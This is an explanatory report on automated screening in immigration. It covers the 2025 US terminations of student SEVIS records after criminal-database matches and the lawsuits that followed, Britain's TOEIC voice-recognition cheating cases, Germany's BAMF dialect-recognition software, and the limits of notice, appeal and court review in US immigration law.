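Under federal regulations, a criminal record counts as a failure to maintain student status only if it includes a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. An arrest or a dismissed charge does not count. A student can also lose status for other reasons, such as working without permission or giving the government false information.

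Akshar Patel, the student in Reyes's case, was arrested for reckless driving in November 2018. The charge was dismissed three months later (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 2025). He said he had disclosed the matter to the government at least twice, and it had let him stay.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, had faced a misdemeanor shoplifting charge in Texas. Prosecutors dropped it in 2023 after she completed an awareness course and community service. The spreadsheet that officials used had "DISMISSED" next to her charge.

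In a third case, the government terminated the record of Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer, without knowing how his arrest had been resolved. Police had arrested him for drunk driving in 2022, and the case ended without a conviction. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), the government said the outcome was "unknown" to it at the time of the match.

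Other students said they had no criminal history. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes a Michigan lawsuit whose plaintiffs had never faced a criminal charge in the United States. Some of these students may have been among the 23 false matches. Others may have been in the database for another reason, since it also holds records of crime victims' dealings with the police.

In the cases of Patel, Bushireddy and Mashatti, officials erred by treating an arrest as a ground for ending student status. They had identified the three students correctly, and no one disputed what police had accused them of.

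### What students were told

Most students learned from their university that their records had been terminated. According to a complaint from the ACLU of New Jersey (2025) on behalf of Rutgers students, all but one of the plaintiffs found out only from a university employee who had seen the termination in SEVIS. Bushireddy's university wrote to her the day after her record was terminated. Patel's lawyer told Reyes that none of the about 125 students he represented had received a warning.

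The explanation in SEVIS was "Individual identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked." A student could not tell from this wording which of the two had happened, or which incident the government was relying on. Bushireddy had to guess that it was the shoplifting charge.

This explanation appeared under the category "otherwise failing to maintain status", which someone had picked from a drop-down menu. The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, conceded that the category was "not necessarily the right one". His best guess was that staff chose it because it had a box for typing in details. But Homeland Security's website said that students in this category had lost their permission to work and must leave the country immediately or apply for reinstatement.

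The government gave students no chance to respond before it terminated their records. Students like Bushireddy and Mashatti could not use the Privacy Act, which lets people sue to correct federal records, because it covers only citizens, permanent residents and nationals of certain countries, and India is not among them. In practice, a student who wanted to object had to hire a lawyer and go to court. Reyes pointed out that if the government had written to Patel beforehand, he would have replied that he was in status, and the lawsuit would have been unnecessary.

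### The argument that nobody lost status

The government mainly argued that terminating a record in SEVIS does not end a student's lawful status. Walker told Reyes that Patel had been lawfully present all along. He described the termination as a "red flag" to prompt a university or another agency to look into the student, and said its effect depended on how the university reacted. In Bushireddy's case, the government also argued that normally only an immigration judge or USCIS can end a student's status.

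This argument has some merit, since terminating a record doesn't deport anyone and the government would still have had to bring removal proceedings. The courts rejected it because it contradicted what the government had told students and universities. In Mashatti's case, Judge Richard Leon answered the argument with "Horsefeathers!" Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who decided Bushireddy's case, cited the stated reason for the termination, the instructions on the website, and a State Department manual that calls SEVIS the "definitive record" of student status. The government had told her that the website was wrong, and later that it could be right.

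Even on the government's account, the terminations harmed students. Walker acknowledged that some universities had told students they could not attend classes. If those students still had lawful status, they were missing classes because of a misleading database entry. Reyes suggested that officials could have asked the universities in writing to check the students, without terminating any records.

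### The records come back

By late April there were about 60 lawsuits, some with dozens of plaintiffs. Judges in many of them issued temporary restraining orders that required the government to reactivate records or barred it from acting on the terminations. On April 25, 2025, the government announced that it would restore the records, including those of students who had not sued. By then it had lost in dozens of cases, according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

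The restoration was incomplete. SEVIS still shows that a record was terminated and then restored, because staff can't delete a record's history. The State Department apparently did not restore the visas it had revoked. Students without a visa could stay and study, but if they went home, they would need a new one to return, and a consular officer could refuse it. Under Rubio's March 25 cable, a terminated SEVIS record also triggered a social media check, so a dismissed traffic charge could have led an officer to search the posts of a student who applied again that spring.

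A day after the announcement, ICE issued a new termination policy. It lets staff terminate a record if there is evidence that a student is no longer complying with the terms of their status, or once they confirm that the State Department has revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. Leon noted that the policy does not specify whether an arrest is enough. Under the policy's terms, students cannot rely on it to claim any right. Critics cited by AIP argue that the department was rewriting its regulations without the formal process.

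Under the policy's visa provision, a student who loses a visa over an opinion article, as Öztürk did, can also lose their SEVIS record.

### The litigation since

Judges disagreed about whether students still needed protection once they had their records back. Sooknanan thought the termination of Bushireddy's record was probably unlawful, but on May 14 she refused a preliminary injunction because the restoration had removed the immediate harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. Eight days later White granted one covering affected students nationwide. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reported that he wanted to give them "a measure of stability and certainty".

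The government asked White to narrow this injunction after the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in another case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting, in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay* (2025) kept the injunction nationwide because the Supreme Court had not decided whether the restriction applies to lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. White clarified that officials could arrest a student based on new information unrelated to the termination.

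*Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, put these terms into effect that November. The government may not impose any legal disadvantage on students because of the spring terminations, and it needs the court's approval to undo a restoration for reasons outside the regulations. The order protects only people affected by the 2025 terminations, so it would not help a student whose record the government terminates under the new policy.

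Final rulings for individual students followed in 2026. Patel won on February 27, as New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student’s status* reported, and Bushireddy won on March 18. A South Dakota court ruled for a postdoctoral researcher with a dismissed drunk driving charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). Leon wrote that the government "should be ashamed of itself" when he ruled for Mashatti on July 9.

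The government argued that restoring the records left the courts nothing to decide. Leon found that courts had rejected this argument almost unanimously, because officials promised only that they had no plans to terminate the same record again for the same reason.

All four students won because the terminations were arbitrary, meaning the government had no reasonable legal basis for them. Sooknanan and Leon therefore did not decide whether the lack of notice also violated the constitutional right to due process.

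Two broader challenges continued in 2026. In March, a Boston judge mostly refused to dismiss a suit by the Presidents' Alliance, a higher education group, over both the terminations and the visa revocations. She held that courts could review the government's actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). Two days earlier, Sooknanan had written that no court could review the visa revocations. In July, Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026) reported that a federal court in Oakland had also let students' claims against the initiative proceed.

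### Why there is still no error rate

The government was not necessarily wrong about all 5,500 students, even though it restored their records and kept losing in court. It restored the records all at once, without sorting justified terminations from unjustified ones. The students who sued are also not a random sample, since someone with a dismissed speeding case had more reason to sue than someone with a conviction for a violent felony.

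Homeland Security could count how many of the 6,400 people had a conviction that met the regulation's criteria, because its spreadsheets listed the charges and many of the outcomes. No such count has come out in these cases.

Based on the published numbers, the false positive rate was at most about 0.5%. That is the share of checked students the government would have wrongly flagged if all 6,400 flags were wrong.

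The matching software found people who were in the database, and staff removed most of the false matches. Officials then treated the remaining matches as a list of student records to terminate. A slower process with the same instruction might have had the same result, so it would be unfair to blame the software for the terminations.

Speed still made the problem harder to notice. The regulation was clear, and a reviewer needed only seconds to see that a charge had been dismissed. Deciding whether a post in Arabic supports terrorism takes longer and requires far more judgment. If officials handle flagged posts at the pace of the April emails, they will not have time to read the posts.

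## Voice analysis in British and German immigration cases

In 2014 the British government began canceling foreign students' visas because software that compared voice recordings suggested that someone else had taken their spoken English tests. Germany's asylum office uses voice software to estimate where applicants come from based on their dialects. Both governments have released figures of a kind that US agencies have not released for speech screening, and thousands of the British cases reached a judge.

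### How a testing company looked for impostors

From April 2011 most foreign students in Britain needed an approved English test for a visa. One option was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit. In February 2014 the BBC's Panorama program showed organized cheating at two test centers, where proxies took the speaking test for candidates and invigilators read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS to check its results. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published the fullest account of what followed, *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

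When a proxy takes the test for many candidates, the same voice appears in recordings under many names. ETS searched its recordings for such matches with voice recognition software that it had never used on this test. The software flagged 58,464 (88%) of the 66,471 tests taken in Britain and abroad between 2011 and 2014. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the rest because there was at least some doubt.

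ETS called a result "invalid" if it saw clear evidence of cheating, and "questionable" if the evidence was weaker or it distrusted the result for another reason, such as many invalid tests at the same center. It classified 33,663 British tests as invalid and 22,476 as questionable, and cleared 2,222. It also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at their test center, but the Home Office could not tell the auditors how many. An honest candidate could therefore come under suspicion because other people at the center had cheated. ETS cleared none of the 2,039 tests from three Manchester colleges controlled by a criminal group.

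### From a spreadsheet to removal

The Home Office canceled the visas of people with invalid results, refused their pending applications and told them to leave the country immediately. It did not let them retake the test. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to pass another test and attend an interview if they wanted an extension. Some students learned of the accusation from their college.

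Officials first had to match the people on ETS's lists to their own records. By February 2016 they had about 51,000 potential matches, counting both invalid and questionable results. Caseworkers then confirmed the identities of 11,231 people with invalid results, but another 16,430 matches to invalid results remained unconfirmed. By March 2019 the Home Office had taken action against about 25,000 people with a TOEIC flag, though not always because of the test. At least 11,356 people had left the country, including 2,468 whom the government forcibly removed.

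Courts convicted 25 people of organizing fraud in the tests, and the Manchester group had charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180. The scores were also suspicious, since 92% of those on the invalid speaking tests were at the level of fluent speakers, while those ETS cleared had a normal spread. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had probably been widespread. But it also found 100 invalid tests with speaking scores too low for a student visa, which would be odd if hired proxies had taken them. The Home Office had not investigated such anomalies.

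### Two experts, two estimates of error

For two years the Home Office acted on the results without an expert opinion on the method. Five civil servants had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology.

In the first expert report, a specialist working for the National Union of Students estimated in 2015 that the software could be wrong about 1% to 20% of recordings and human listeners up to 30% of the time. On that basis, ETS could have wrongly accused up to 2,000 people. That is about 6% of the invalid results, which is the product of the two upper error rates, so the estimate seems to assume that the software and the listeners made independent mistakes. But two similar voices could fool both. Half of the few recordings the specialist heard were not good enough for voice recognition.

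In 2016 the Home Office commissioned a second specialist, a senior colleague of the first. He estimated that substantially fewer than 1% of the people with invalid results, or under 350, were innocent. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on another ETS test and reasoned that the listeners must have removed most of these errors, since they had rejected 42% of the software's matches.

The 42% can also count against his estimate. If the software was wrong only 2% of the time, the listeners rejected many correct matches. But if most of their rejections were right, the software was wrong far more often than the 2% in the pilot, and he should not have based his estimate on it. The recordings could have settled this, but neither specialist heard many of them, knew which software ETS had used, or had data on the listeners' accuracy. ETS had not tested the method on a control group.

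ETS declared 534 of 8,013 overseas tests invalid, or about 7%. If nearly all the overseas candidates were honest and all 534 results were mistakes, then at that rate ETS would have falsely accused roughly 1,700 of, say, 25,000 honest candidates in Britain, or 5% of those with invalid results. The true number could be much lower, since some overseas candidates presumably cheated. It could also be higher if the British recordings were worse, or if ETS compared each one with more voices.

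All these estimates depend on each recording having been stored under the right name. Some of the test centers handling the files were criminal enterprises. In July 2016, experts for both sides said they could not be completely confident in ETS's data because the audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. Some students obtained their recordings and heard a stranger's voice. Either a proxy had taken the test or someone had attached the wrong file to the student's name, and voice recognition can't show which happened. Another student had bank records showing that he was in London on the day he had supposedly taken the test in Leicester, but they didn't rule out his having sent a proxy.

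### What the courts asked of students

The Immigration Act 2014 removed students' right to appeal directly against a refusal to let them stay. They could ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, or make a human rights claim and appeal if the Home Office refused it. Some people covered by the earlier rules could appeal only from abroad.

In *SM and Qadir* (March 2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears second-stage immigration appeals, criticized the Home Office's witnesses for lacking expertise. It still held that the evidence as a whole, including the pattern of marks, was just enough to require an answer from the students. They won because the judges believed their testimony. In a High Court case in January 2017, the government's representatives conceded that neither ETS's assessment nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that a particular person had cheated. The court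 nevertheless accepted that the expert report gave real weight to ETS's findings.

A student's ability to testify in person matters when testimony decides the case. In December 2017, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Ahsan* that appeals from abroad did not adequately protect students' rights, although it had accepted such appeals in 2015. The ruling came too late for many people, as at least 8,343 had already left Britain within two years of the Home Office flagging them.

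The Upper Tribunal then reconsidered the evidence in the case of two Indian students. In a preliminary ruling, *DK and RK (Parliamentary Privilege; Evidence) India* (2021), it said that tribunals must decide on the evidence before them, not on opinions that others express outside court. These included a report in which the APPG on TOEIC, a cross-party group of members of Parliament, wrote of "mounting evidence of an immense injustice".

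In the main ruling, *DK and RK* (2022), the tribunal called the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" to require a response from anyone whose test ETS attributed to a proxy. It also said the burden of proving dishonesty stays with the government throughout. This corrected a common reading of *Qadir*, shared by the National Audit Office, that students had to prove their innocence. In practice the difference is small, because a student without a convincing answer will probably lose.

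The standard of proof makes this especially hard on innocent people, because the government has to show only that cheating is more likely than not. Even by the highest error estimate from the students' expert, about 94% of the invalid results were correct. If an invalid result is enough to prove cheating unless the student can rebut it, it is also enough against each of the 2,000 innocent people in that estimate.

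The recording was the obvious evidence for a rebuttal, but ETS did not release recordings at first. It told one student that it had destroyed the data after two years. ETS later said it would provide copies on request, but a law firm representing dozens of students complained that the students received short clips without data showing the time and place of recording. The charity Migrant Voice told the auditors that many students had spent more than £40,000 on court challenges.

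After the 2022 decision, the Home Office told Parliament that it saw no need for "any major change in our approach to ETS cases". According to a later Upper Tribunal decision, the Home Office filed generic evidence about the fraud in one appeal, along with a report by the speech expert Professor French, a caseworker's statement from June 2022, and the spreadsheet in which ETS had reported the student's result.

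### What a 40% success rate measures

By March 2019 people with a TOEIC flag had won 3,714 first-tier appeals and lost 5,563, a success rate of 40%. The breakdown by ETS result shows that this figure should not be treated as an error rate for the voice analysis.

| ETS result | Appeals the person won | Appeals the Home Office won | Person's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 2,664 | 3,399 | 44% |
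| Questionable | 972 | 2,054 | 32% |
| Cleared | 78 | 110 | 41% |

People whose tests ETS had cleared won their appeals almost as often as people with invalid results. The cleared group's appeals were presumably about something other than the test, and many of the other group's appeals might have been too.

The Home Office analyzed only its first 385 defeats, up to September 2016. In 17% of them the judge believed that the person had taken the test legitimately, and in 57% the government had failed to prove cheating. The second group probably includes both innocent people and cheats. The same 17% share of all 2,664 wins by people with invalid results would be about 450 people, more than the Home Office's expert thought possible. But later appeals were often decided on family life. In May 2018, 15 of the 18 people who won had a British relative, while none of the 10 who lost did.

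A lost appeal doesn't show that the accusation was right, either. In August 2016 a court ruled against a student who spoke fluent English, reasoning that fluent speakers might still cheat because they lacked confidence or time. Thousands of others left Britain, and some couldn't get the legal help they needed while abroad.

The success rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. The British figure falls from 40% to 30% if it includes all of the roughly 12,500 appeals, including those that people withdrew or judges dismissed without a hearing. In Germany, Left party lawmakers calculated that asylum seekers won 18% of the cases in which a court ruled on the merits in 2024. The asylum office's figure is about half that, because it counts cases that ended without such a ruling as if the court had upheld the office's decision. Both German figures appear in the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende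 Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to parliament that reprints the lawmakers' questions.

Even the higher German rate leaves out most refusals that were later reversed. Of the 15,424 people who received protection in 2024 after an initial refusal, only 6,913 got it from a court. Most of the others got it when the asylum office changed its decision or through a new application. Some of these reversals corrected mistakes, but others reflected a new assessment of conditions in the person's home country.

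### Estimating origin from a dialect

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software since 2017. It applies the software to people over 14 who have no valid passport or whose documents it doubts. This group could be large, since 65.4% of first-time asylum applicants in 2025 had no passport or identity card. *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, describes Germany as the only country actively using such technology.

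An official dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their native language for two or three minutes. The software analyzes the sounds, how often each occurs, and the sentence structure. It compares them with statistical models of the dialects it covers and produces a report of probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Officials then consider whether the most likely dialect fits the place the applicant claims to come from.

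The *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, the office's instructions for staff, describes the analysis as an optional aid. Another instruction, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says it can help confirm or disprove the country of origin. Staff can repeat a poor recording, and since late 2022 they have not had to import the report into the case file by hand, according to BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022). If the report contradicts the applicant, the officer can ask about it at the asylum hearing. If doubts remain, the office can in exceptional cases commission a linguist, who works from a new recording. The office has used such experts since 1998, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018).

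### How often the dialect software is wrong

The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, another answer to Left party lawmakers, gives the most detailed figures. The lawmakers had asked for error rates by language. In August 2022, the government replied that no error rate exists because the results only indicate origin and do not prove it. It did give recognition rates of about 85% for the five Arabic dialects together, 77.7% for Pashto, and 73.07% for Dari and Persian. The Arabic rate had been about 80% until the office retrained its models in 2021.

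A recognition rate of 85% means the software gets 15% of test recordings wrong. In 2021, 22.5% of the reports on first-time applicants without passports did not support their stated origin. Suppose the software contradicted 15% of truthful applicants and 95% of those who gave a false origin. The 2021 results would then imply that about 9% of applicants gave a false origin and that about 60% of the contradicting reports concerned truthful applicants.

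The real errors are not spread so evenly. The table shows how often reports supported applicants' claims.

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 89.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Iraq | 87.1% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Syria | 73.0% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Egypt | 81.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Sudan | 64.0% | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemen | Under 10 cases | 91.3% | 27.8% |

A change in the software or a small number of cases seems likelier to explain the 2022 results for Yemenis than a sudden, large drop in their truthfulness, though the government did not give a reason. The software has models for five Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), but none specifically for Yemen or Sudan. It may therefore classify a truthful Sudanese applicant as coming from another country.

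Linguists also doubt that dialects have such clear borders. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, the linguist Mark Liberman called the idea of drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". The office added all three to the software in July 2022 and dropped Pashto in April 2023. People who come from border regions or have lived in several countries may not speak a pure form of any of the modeled dialects.

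An independent evaluation might resolve some of this. BAMF had expected results from one in the second quarter of 2018, but said in a July 2022 freedom of information reply that an evaluation was still planned (BAMF, 2022). A technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but the Verfassungsblog reported that, as of June 2026, the results were unpublished and had no release date. Mrkaja (2025) investigated BAMF's digital tools in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* and judged them expensive, prone to error and seldom helpful. The dialect software had cost about €4 million by August 2022.

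### What applicants could see and challenge

Students in the British cases knew what the government accused them of, but many could not get the recording behind the accusation. They usually had no chance to respond before the Home Office canceled their visas. In Germany, staff explain the procedure to applicants before recording them and tell them that the report will go into their file. Applicants can dispute the result at the hearing, before anyone decides their case. This is an advantage, because they can mention a childhood near a border or years spent in another country.

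Applicants still cannot find out how the software reached its result or how much that result counted in the decision. The office could not say precisely how officers weigh the reports, according to the Verfassungsblog, and it does not specifically train them to resist automation bias. When lawmakers asked whether applicants could request a second test or a linguist, the government mentioned only the linguist's report that the office can commission in exceptional cases.

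In Britain, people lost their visas because of an invalid result, so judges had to decide whether the method was good enough. The German report is officially just one clue among several. An officer can doubt an applicant's story because of the report and then refuse asylum because the story is not credible, which makes the software's part in the decision hard to isolate in court. No court cases about the German software were pending in June 2026.

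That month the German government was also considering searching what applicants post online. The interior ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), would add a section to the Asylum Act on automated comparison with publicly accessible internet data.

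## The notice, reasons and appeals the law provides

Unlike asylum seekers in Germany, people flagged by US officials don't always get a hearing. Their right to respond depends mostly on where they are and on their immigration status. The table covers five situations and is based mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) and on immigration statutes and regulations.

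| Position | Notice | Access to evidence | Appeal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicant abroad | The refusal and the legal provision, except on crime and security grounds | None required | No formal appeal; can reapply | Almost none |
| Visa holder in the country | After revocation, "if practicable" | None required | None, unless removal proceedings follow | Only in removal proceedings, if revocation is the sole ground |
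| Green card applicant in the country | Written reasons | Usually damaging information they don't know about | Usually none, but can renew the application before an immigration judge | Very limited for discretionary refusals |
| Permanent resident | Formal charges before any loss of status | As in removal proceedings | As in removal proceedings | As in removal proceedings |
| Anyone in removal proceedings | Written allegations and charges | What DHS submits, but not its other files | Board of Immigration Appeals | Court of appeals, after a final order |

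Consular officers who find an applicant inadmissible must normally say so in writing and cite the provision of law. Congress exempted crime and security grounds from this duty, as the Supreme Court's *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) explains. An officer who refuses someone for endorsing terrorism therefore need not give a reason. Even a citation would not tell the applicant which social media post led to the refusal, or whether officials had checked the right account.

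Supervisors review refused immigrant visas, but the State Department has no uniform appeals process. Bills in Congress in the 1980s and 2010s would have created a Board of Visa Appeals. The online portal can show an application as "refused" while the consulate is still checking it. Most courts let applicants sue over unreasonable delay at that stage, according to the Congressional Research Service, but winning only forces the consulate to decide.

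When a visa holder is already in the country, State Department regulations require consular officers to give them notice of a revocation if practicable, unless the department instructs otherwise. These exceptions leave room for a "silent" revocation like the one proposed for Öztürk. A visa holder who returns from abroad is legally an applicant for admission again. A border officer can revoke the visa on the spot and may be able to order removal without a hearing before a judge.

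USCIS regulations generally require the agency to tell green card applicants inside the country about damaging information they don't know of, and to let them rebut it, before refusing their applications. This right would be especially useful against a mistaken flag, because someone whose file contains a stranger's posts could point out the mistake. Applicants whom the May 2026 memo sends to a consulate instead would lose this protection.

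Courts can do little about discretionary refusals. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts may not review a USCIS decision to revoke an approved visa petition, which is the first step toward many green cards. *The Supreme Court Cuts Off Judicial Review of USCIS Decisions Again*, an analysis by the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, argues that the ruling effectively applied the bar on review to people outside removal proceedings without properly considering whether it should. The Fourth Circuit had also refused to review such a revocation in *Polfliet v. Cuccinelli* (2020), but noted that a court might still hear the claims after removal proceedings. An applicant may therefore have to go through removal proceedings before a court can review the case.

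Permanent residents generally keep their status until an immigration judge orders their removal, although DHS can rescind some green cards within five years if the holder was never eligible. In removal proceedings, people can hire a lawyer at their own expense and respond to the evidence. DHS must prove deportability by clear and convincing evidence.

Immigration courts have looser rules of evidence than ordinary courts. The only tests for admitting evidence are relevance and fundamental fairness, according to the Justice Department's *Evidence*. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Ricardo Mercado-Martinez* (2026) requires judges to presume that Form I-213, the government's standard record on a deportable person, is reliable unless specific evidence rebuts it. That case was about whether a man was a noncitizen. If judges apply the same presumption to statements about someone's posts,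 a software error copied onto the form would be presumed reliable too.

### Why courts don't review visa refusals

Under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, courts generally do not review visa refusals by consular officers. Foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter, and Congress has not authorized courts to hear their challenges. The main exception is for American citizens who argue that a refusal violates their own constitutional rights.

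In the leading case, *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to academic conferences. His views made him inadmissible, and the Attorney General refused to waive the bar, saying that Mandel had gone beyond the approved purposes of an earlier trip. The professors claimed a First Amendment right to hear him in person. The Supreme Court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", courts will neither look behind it nor weigh it against the listeners' rights.

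In *Kerry v. Din* (2015), an American woman challenged the refusal of her Afghan husband's visa under a terrorism provision. She lost 5–4, but the majority disagreed about why. Three justices found she had no constitutional right at stake. Two others assumed she might have one, but thought citing the provision was reason enough unless she could show that officials had acted in bad faith.

The Supreme Court settled the first point nine years later in *Muñoz*, holding that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a noncitizen spouse admitted. Sandra Muñoz therefore could not use due process to get her husband's visa refusal reviewed. The consulate had refused her husband, a Salvadoran, in 2015 under a provision on unlawful activity. The couple guessed that it had taken his tattoos as a sign of gang membership, and sent evidence that the tattoos had no gang connection. Several levels of officials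 reviewed the file without changing the result. The couple learned that their guess was right only after they sued, when a State Department lawyer gave a sworn statement. The government also showed the trial judge confidential information identifying the husband as a gang member.

*Mandel* allows narrow court review when a consulate refuses someone over their opinions, because Americans can claim a right to hear that person. But if the government only has to cite the right provision, the court will never examine how often the software misreads posts. The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) argues that excluding someone purely for a political viewpoint fails even the *Mandel* test. Higher courts have vacated two of the three district court rulings it cites for this. In the same appeal, the government wants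 to apply *Mandel* to people already in the country, while the professors say it covers only those seeking to enter.

### How long a person must wait for a judge

A provision of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1201(i), allows consular officers and the Secretary of State to revoke visas whenever they choose. The statute forbids judicial review of a revocation except in removal proceedings where the revocation is the only ground for removal. The government can therefore prevent review under this exception by not starting proceedings or by adding another charge. In a 2006 *Decision and Order*, a federal court observed that an immigration judge appeared to be free to examine a revocation. But the judge would have few standards to apply, since the statute leaves revocation to the officials' discretion.

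Section 1252 of the same title limits the courts in several other ways.

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1252(a)(2)(B) | Bars review of many discretionary decisions |
| 1252(a)(2)(D) | Preserves constitutional and legal questions for a court of appeals reviewing a removal order |
| 1252(b)(9) | Sends claims that arise from removal into the review of a final removal order |
| 1252(f)(1) | Stops lower courts from blocking certain enforcement provisions for whole groups |
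| 1252(g) | Bars suits over decisions to start proceedings, adjudicate cases or carry out removal orders |

Khalil's case shows how section 1252(b)(9) can delay a detained person's challenge in court. He had filed a habeas petition, which asks a federal judge to decide whether a detention is lawful, and a district judge ordered his release. In January 2026, the Third Circuit's *Mahmoud Khalil v. President, United States of America* (2026) held that the district court had no jurisdiction. A dissent in the Third Circuit's *Order Denying Rehearing En Banc* (2026) recounts that Khalil had to wait until he could challenge a final removal order. He had already spent more than 100 days in detention.

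Judge Arianna Freeman, who dissented from the January decision, called Mahmoud Khalil's arguments "now-or-never claims", according to Arab News' *Court ruling jeopardizes freedom for pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil*. The majority answered that the legal system routinely makes people wait to raise their claims. It does, but winning later can't undo the time someone spent in detention.

Other appeals courts have split. In July 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for the government on this point in Mahdawi's case, and two days later the Fourth Circuit allowed similar claims by Khan Suri, as the American Association of University Professors noted. Whether a judge hears a petition promptly may therefore depend on where the person is when they file it. The association's own suit raises a separate question, because an organization cannot be in removal proceedings and so would have no later chance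 to object.

The Justice Department's *Govt Opp to Motion to Stay Mandate* (2026) argues that Khalil should raise his claims in immigration proceedings and then in a court of appeals. This route can work for a purely legal question. It is much less suited to finding out how officials built a case, because the immigration judge doesn't allow discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony before trial) and the court of appeals normally relies on the record from those proceedings.

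### How far a judge can question the Secretary of State

The foreign-policy ground leaves immigration judges the least to decide. The main precedent, which did not involve speech, concerned Mario Ruiz Massieu, a former deputy attorney general of Mexico who entered the United States in 1995. The government failed four times to extradite him. It also tried to deport him, relying on a letter in which the Secretary of State warned that his presence would damage cooperation with Mexico. An immigration judge ended the case because the government had offered no other evidence that the Secretary's view was reasonable.

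The Board of Immigration Appeals reversed that decision in *In re Mario Salvador Ruiz-Massieu* (1999), holding that a letter giving "facially reasonable and bona fide" reasons is enough to prove deportability. The judge can check that the stated reasons concern foreign policy but cannot demand evidence that they are right. Otherwise, the Board reasoned, immigration judges would be deciding what American foreign policy should be.

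The Board compared the letter to a certified record of a criminal conviction, which an immigration judge can't reopen either. But a conviction follows a trial or a guilty plea, while the Secretary can sign a letter without hearing from the person it names. The Board anticipated this objection and replied that Congress had chosen to give the decision to the Secretary.

It left open what would happen if the Secretary gave no reason or a clearly unreasonable one, or if someone denied being the person named in the letter. A victim of mistaken identity might still have a defense. If officials had instead misread someone's post, that person would have a much harder time, because disproving the officials' reading would mean examining the basis for the letter.

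Ruiz Massieu also made no claim under the law's special rule for lawful beliefs, statements and associations. To deport someone over these, the Secretary must personally find that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign-policy interest, and must report the finding to Congress. *Matter of M-K-* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision in Khalil's case, applied the 1999 precedent to a letter from Rubio that rested on Khalil's part in protests. It held that the letter was sufficient evidence, and that telling Khalil the charge was based on the Secretary's determination was sufficient notice.

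Khalil also had no right to discovery. He could have asked for a subpoena, but the rules would have required him to state what he expected to prove with the documents, which is difficult without having seen them. The Board upheld a second charge, that he had failed to disclose an internship with a UN agency on his green card application. When he sought a waiver of that charge, the Board relied on the letter again, ruling that it alone outweighed his ties to his American wife and son.

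The evidence about how officials compiled Khalil's file came largely from the professors' trial, not from his own case. The Board of Immigration Appeals acknowledged this evidence but refused to send the case back for an immigration judge to consider it. It said a court of appeals could do so and could also hear his constitutional claims.

Mahdawi did better at first, because an immigration judge found that the government had not proved its charge. The Board relied solely on the Secretary's determination to overturn that finding, according to the ACLU's *Letter Regarding Board of Immigration Appeals Decision in Petitioner's Case*.

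### Weighing the procedure for an AI flag

The Constitution may require more than the procedures that statutes and agency rules provide. Courts usually decide whether it does with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who had lost disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error and how far additional safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court held that a chance to respond in writing before the cutoff, with a hearing available afterward, was enough.

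The Court also considered error statistics. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of the decisions, depending on the denominator. The justices thought that such figures rarely measure fairness satisfactorily, and their caution applies equally to the British appeal rates.

The Supreme Court applied the same test in 1982 to a permanent resident returning from a short trip abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Judicial Review of Immigration Matters* describes due process in immigration cases as flexible and dependent on the interests involved.

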